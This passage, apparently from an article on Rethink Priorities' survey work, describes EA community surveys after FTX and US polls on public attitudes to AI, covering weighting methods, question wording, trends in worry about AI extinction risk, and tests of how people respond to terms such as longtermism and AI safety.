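The main documented use of the answers was as a baseline for a smaller survey a year later. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported on 398 people, most of them reached through the EA Forum or by emailing earlier respondents. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse, yet they remembered being less satisfied after the collapse than they were at the time of the new survey. Some had probably misremembered, since those whom the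 team could match to their earlier answers had given higher scores at the time than they later recalled. The team also thought it plausible that satisfaction had kept falling as details emerged and then partly recovered.

Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 16 per cent cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason, compared with 13 per cent for FTX. Almost a third of the whole sample had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas. A commenter argued that the unhappiest members had probably left and so were missing from the survey, which would mean that satisfaction had fallen further than the results showed. Moss and his co-authors thought this was possible, but that the survey could also overstate the fall, because angry people may be keener to answer. Average satisfaction in the full 2024 survey was 7.11, almost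 the same as the 7.16 for the whole 2022 round. Neither FTX report describes a decision that an organisation made because of the results.

### Groups, leaders and the choice of questions

Moss also posted the results of a 2020 survey of local EA groups. In 2024 Rethink Priorities worked with CEA and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people from the movement's central organisations. Respondents answered questions about funding needs and which skills and hires would be most valuable. A shorter version for other organisations received only seven replies. Both samples are too small to show what the movement's employers want in general.

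Those central organisations also influence what the EA Survey covers. When a forum user asked about adding questions, Moss answered that Rethink Priorities would include them if the organisations it works with wanted them. The 2014 team made donations a main focus of its results, and found that the median effective altruist in its sample had given $450 in a year. The survey has not asked about donations since 2020.

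## Polls and experiments on public attitudes to AI

Polls of the American public are easier to correct than the EA Survey, because census data show the number of adults by age, sex, race and education. The department uses these data to estimate how many Americans worry about AI, want the government to regulate it, or expect it to cause human extinction.

### From an online sample to a national estimate

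The department recruited people for its first 2023 poll on AI through Prolific, whose members are not representative of the country. Poststratification corrects for this by weighting each group's answers by the group's share of the population.

In an invented example, a group makes up 30 per cent of the sample but 50 per cent of the population. In the sample, 70 per cent of the group and 40 per cent of everyone else support a policy. Raw support is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 per cent. Counting the group at its true share of the population changes the estimate to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 per cent.

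Real polls have to correct for many characteristics at once, and even a sample of 2,400 may contain nobody who is, say, a retired Republican graduate on a low income in Vermont. The department therefore starts with a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. The model predicts an answer for every combination of these characteristics, drawing on data from similar groups when a group is small. The analysts then average the predictions, weighting each by the number of Americans with that combination.

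None of this helps if the members of a group who join online panels think differently from those who don't. Suppose that in the invented example only 50 per cent of the whole group supports the policy, but support is higher among those who joined the panel. True national support is then 45 per cent, and weighting has made the estimate less accurate by moving it from 49 to 55 per cent.

Questions about technology are especially vulnerable to unrepresentative samples. For Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, Elsey, Sleegers and Moss surveyed 1,370 adults in November 2024 about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reddit users are much more likely to have tried one, and this had severely biased an earlier sample, so the team balanced its recruitment by social media use. As a check, it also estimated approval of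 the president, which many other pollsters measure, and got a figure close to their average. This didn't rule out a sample with too many people who like new gadgets, so the team accepted that its figures for chatbot use might be too high.

An online sample could instead slightly understate concern about AI, because people who seldom used the internet tended to be more concerned in the April 2023 poll.

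### The 2023 polls

Rethink Priorities dates its first poll of 2023 to 14 April, although the description of the poll's methods gives 21 April. Elsey and Moss wrote the report and designed the survey with their colleague Will McAuliffe. Part of the poll repeated questions from the polling company YouGov and Monmouth University to find out whether different wording would change the answers.

An open letter had recently called for a pause on some kinds of AI research. One version of YouGov's question about the pause included the detail that the letter had more than 1,000 signatories. Elsey and Moss wrote in theirs only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. They also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of medicines.

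YouGov had also asked how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Elsey and Moss thought this was ambiguous, because a respondent could be rating how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them. They split it into two questions, one on how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society, and one on how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50.

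| Question | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Poll it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose | YouGov: 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose |
| Federal agency similar to the FDA | 70% yes, 21% no | Monmouth: 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Worry or concern | 28% worry at least a fair amount in daily life | YouGov: 46% very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race |
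| Extinction caused by AI | 9% at least moderately likely in 10 years, 22% in 50 | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely, with no time limit |
| Overall effect of AI | 48% more good than harm, 31% more harm | Monmouth: 9% more good, 41% more harm |

Support for a pause fell by seven to ten points with the more neutral wording but was still twice as high as opposition. Opinions about AI's overall effect were much less stable. Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves", which may make people think of hostile robots, and offered fewer answer options. Elsey and Moss could not say which difference mattered.

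They also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42 per cent. AI came last of the named threats with 4 per cent, behind pandemics and asteroids, although 22 per cent thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely.

Some respondents might have hidden their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To test for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average estimate was 18 per cent and the median 13 per cent, while 9 per cent of respondents called it that likely themselves. This is consistent with slight under-reporting, but respondents may have misjudged what other Americans think.

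The second poll, reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), took place on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the CAIS statement appeared. Elsey and Moss asked 2,503 people for their views on the statement's full text, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59 per cent of US adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

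That August, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) sorted the written explanations of those who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36 per cent of explanations, was that other problems were more important, particularly climate change. Another 23 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it dangerous in other ways. Others thought AI was not a threat yet. About 9 per cent expected humans to keep control of it, and 5 per cent thought it too unsophisticated to do harm.

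Much of the opposition was therefore to AI's ranking among other risks. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, but that climate change is more urgent, can reasonably disagree with a sentence that ranks AI alongside nuclear war. Answers to the closed question alone would not have distinguished that person from those who thought the whole idea absurd.

### Has concern grown since 2023?

Moss has written on the EA Forum that he would expect concern to be higher now than in the 2023 surveys. The department's own evidence comes from Pulse, a repeated survey of American attitudes to charitable giving and several causes. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reported on 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 more between February and April 2025, and Elsey wrote that report, which Moss edited and reviewed. Both waves repeated the 2023 question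 on daily worry.

Other pollsters have asked different questions for longer. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reported YouGov's late 2024 result on extinction.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
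| Rethink Priorities: worry at least a fair amount in daily life | 28% | 41% | 44% | – |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 36% | – | – |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

Moss was right about daily worry, at least up to 2025. Most of the rise came before the first Pulse wave in summer 2024, and worry barely changed between then and the second wave in early 2025. If worry had not changed between two surveys, a randomly chosen adult from the later one would have a 50 per cent chance of being more worried than one from the earlier one. For an adult in early 2025, the chance was about 59 per cent compared with April 2023, but only 51 per cent compared with summer 2024.

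Pew's measure has hardly changed since 2023, and Gallup's fell and then recovered. Concern about extinction also fell before it rose, and YouGov found an increase during 2025. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

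The highest recent figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Comparing this with the 9 or 22 per cent in Elsey and Moss's first poll doesn't show that fear has risen sharply, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

Support for regulation remains high. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April and found that 48 per cent wanted much more regulation of AI, 27 per cent wanted somewhat more and 4 per cent wanted less. In the same poll, 46 per cent expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 31 per cent expected them to be positive. This is almost the reverse of Elsey and Moss's result on good and harm three years earlier, though the questions differed.

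In 2023 Elsey and Moss predicted that the public would welcome well-designed regulation but that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. A September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, fits that prediction, as Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Experience of AI has also grown. The department's November 2024 survey found that 47 per cent of adults had used a language model. People who used them for work or study thought they had become only about 3 per cent more productive on average. By April 2026, only 26 per cent of YouGov's respondents said they never used AI tools, a broader category than language models.

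The department originally wanted to run Pulse every month to see how opinion responded to events such as the release of a new model. Moss explained in 2024 that a change in funding had reduced the plan to four waves a year, but the second wave came about half a year after the first. Rethink Priorities said in its 2025 report that a third wave would show whether worry had levelled off, but it does not appear to have published one, so its public trend data on AI include nothing from 2026.

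### Which words people like

Effective altruists have long argued about whether to present their work to outsiders as effective altruism, as longtermism, or as work on particular dangers such as AI. Rethink Priorities tested these options in three pilot studies, in which respondents rated how much they liked each one on a seven-point scale.

In the first study, about 1,400 Americans read short descriptions of eight causes, each in a randomly chosen moderate or controversial version. The moderate version for AI was about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the controversial one referred to threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds, but negligible for climate change and pandemics.

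In the second study, about 2,100 Americans rated various ideas by name, by description, or by both. Longtermism did badly in all three conditions, and people chose it most often as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout, while "existential security" did poorly as a name, perhaps because few people could tell what it meant.

The third study compared broad ideas with specific causes among about 1,200 British adults. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. An estimated 78 per cent of people would prefer AI safety to longtermism. Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent mildly liked it.

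Before publishing these results, the team opened six prediction markets on them. Four of the markets were wrong, including one that put the chance of effective giving beating AI safety at 72 per cent. The team had chosen only comparisons with statistically significant results, so the markets are not a fair sample of what people can predict.

The studies can't show why longtermism did badly. Its description was abstract and mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk reduction named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. A better description might have narrowed the gap. Respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparison. The team said it would need to show each person only one item to learn how many people would join a movement under one name rather than another.

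AI has not always done well in the department's tests either. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Long-termism vs existential risk* reported earlier experiments in which educated people responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, but less well to AI risk. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising the public, and jobs and children were the strongest. People may approve of "AI safety" as a cause without seeing extinction as a reason to act.

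The department's most recent published tests concern only effective altruism. In *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) tested taglines that CEA was considering for the movement's website. Those with "do good better", a phrase long associated with the movement, received less support than those with "do the most good".

### Catching false claims of familiarity

A name can only attract or repel people who recognise it. In April 2022 the department surveyed 6,130 Americans to find out how many had heard of effective altruism. It listed the term with 19 unrelated ones so that nobody could guess the subject of the survey. Because respondents often claim to recognise things they have never heard of, those who ticked the term then had to explain what it meant and where they had come across it.

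The researchers graded the explanations by two standards. The permissive standard accepted any broadly accurate answer. But many people can work out from the name that effective altruism means helping others effectively, so the stringent standard required something more specific, such as a mention of using evidence to choose charities or of the philosopher Peter Singer. After weighting, 6.7 per cent of adults passed the permissive standard and 2.6 per cent passed the stringent one. The researchers also excluded anyone who claimed to have heard of people they had made up.

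Even the stringent group included some people who overstated what they knew. About 10 per cent of its members said they had heard of "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term, compared with 3 per cent of the whole sample. Some had probably looked up effective altruism before explaining it. The team thought the true figure might be nearer 2 per cent.

One forum reader still found that far too high and suggested 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The team replied that even 0.1 per cent would mean roughly one moderately engaged effective altruist for every 50 Americans who had heard of the movement, which seemed too high a proportion. This is a reasonable argument against the lowest guess, but it leaves a wide range of possible figures below 2 per cent.

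### Do people have settled views on AI extinction?

Some critics think that the public has no opinion on extinction from AI and that polls on it therefore measure only the effect of their wording. Elsey and Moss warned in their first poll that their questions might elicit "pseudo-opinions", and they started interviews and other qualitative research to learn how people understood the questions. In 2017, Moss had made a similar complaint about morality questionnaires.

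Agree-or-disagree questions add another problem, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Moss's remedy is to check agreement with reversed statements. A pollster could ask half the sample whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and the other half whether it should not. If many people in both halves agree, some of them are agreeing out of habit. The 59 per cent endorsement of the CAIS statement may be somewhat inflated, because the statement was worded in only one direction.

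Pulse contains a rough version of this check. On a scale from −3 to +3, respondents in 2025 averaged 1.2 on a statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 on one in favour of accelerating its development, so they were clearly not agreeing with everything. But they also averaged 1.0 on a statement that AI ethics, such as biased algorithms and privacy, should take priority over more speculative harms. In 2024, agreement with that statement had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement about the danger, although the two statements conflict. Elsey thought both answers reflected a general unease about AI. When the team removed the comparison with speculative harms in 2025, agreement rose to 1.4 and the link with the danger statement grew stronger, which supports that explanation.

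Other evidence also suggests that views on extinction are shallow. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Views can also change quickly. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about the danger of superintelligent AI (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. They had chosen to attend, so other people might have been harder to persuade.

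Polls using the wording of the CAIS statement have also produced different levels of agreement. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70 per cent of voters agreed with the statement, 11 points more than in Elsey and Moss's poll a month earlier. Among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed.

In reply, Elsey and Moss can point out that respondents' answers were consistent. People who worried more, expected more harm or thought extinction more likely were also more likely to support a pause. When Moss and Sleegers read the objections to the CAIS statement, they found recognisable reasons. Moss has said that supporters mentioned experts' warnings, how fast AI seemed to learn and the *Terminator* films, though a reason taken from a film may be weak. The polls are good evidence that more Americans favour caution than oppose it, but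 poor evidence of how probable Americans think extinction is, because those answers depend heavily on the time limit and the options offered.

### Does the pollster have a stake?

AI Impacts, a research group that has compiled polls on AI, cautioned that Rethink Priorities and some other pollsters "may have agendas too". Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid for the language model survey and part of the framing studies. Many people in the movement would like the public to take that risk seriously.

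In the department's usual disclosure, Rethink Priorities states that no candidate or party committee funds it and that it does not poll for any. This does not address the concern, which is about a movement rather than a party. Rethink Priorities' choice of headline also invites suspicion. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release about the year's three studies, led with support for regulation and for the CAIS statement, not with the finding that 72 per cent of Americans worried about AI little or not at all.

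The published results are a better defence. A pollster trying to exaggerate fear of AI is unlikely to have added an opposing view to the pause question, reported less support than YouGov, or publicised the finding that only 4 per cent of people thought AI the most likely cause of extinction. The framing studies also produced unfavourable results for longtermism, an idea that many of the movement's donors value. Pollsters outside the movement have also found large majorities for regulation. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.
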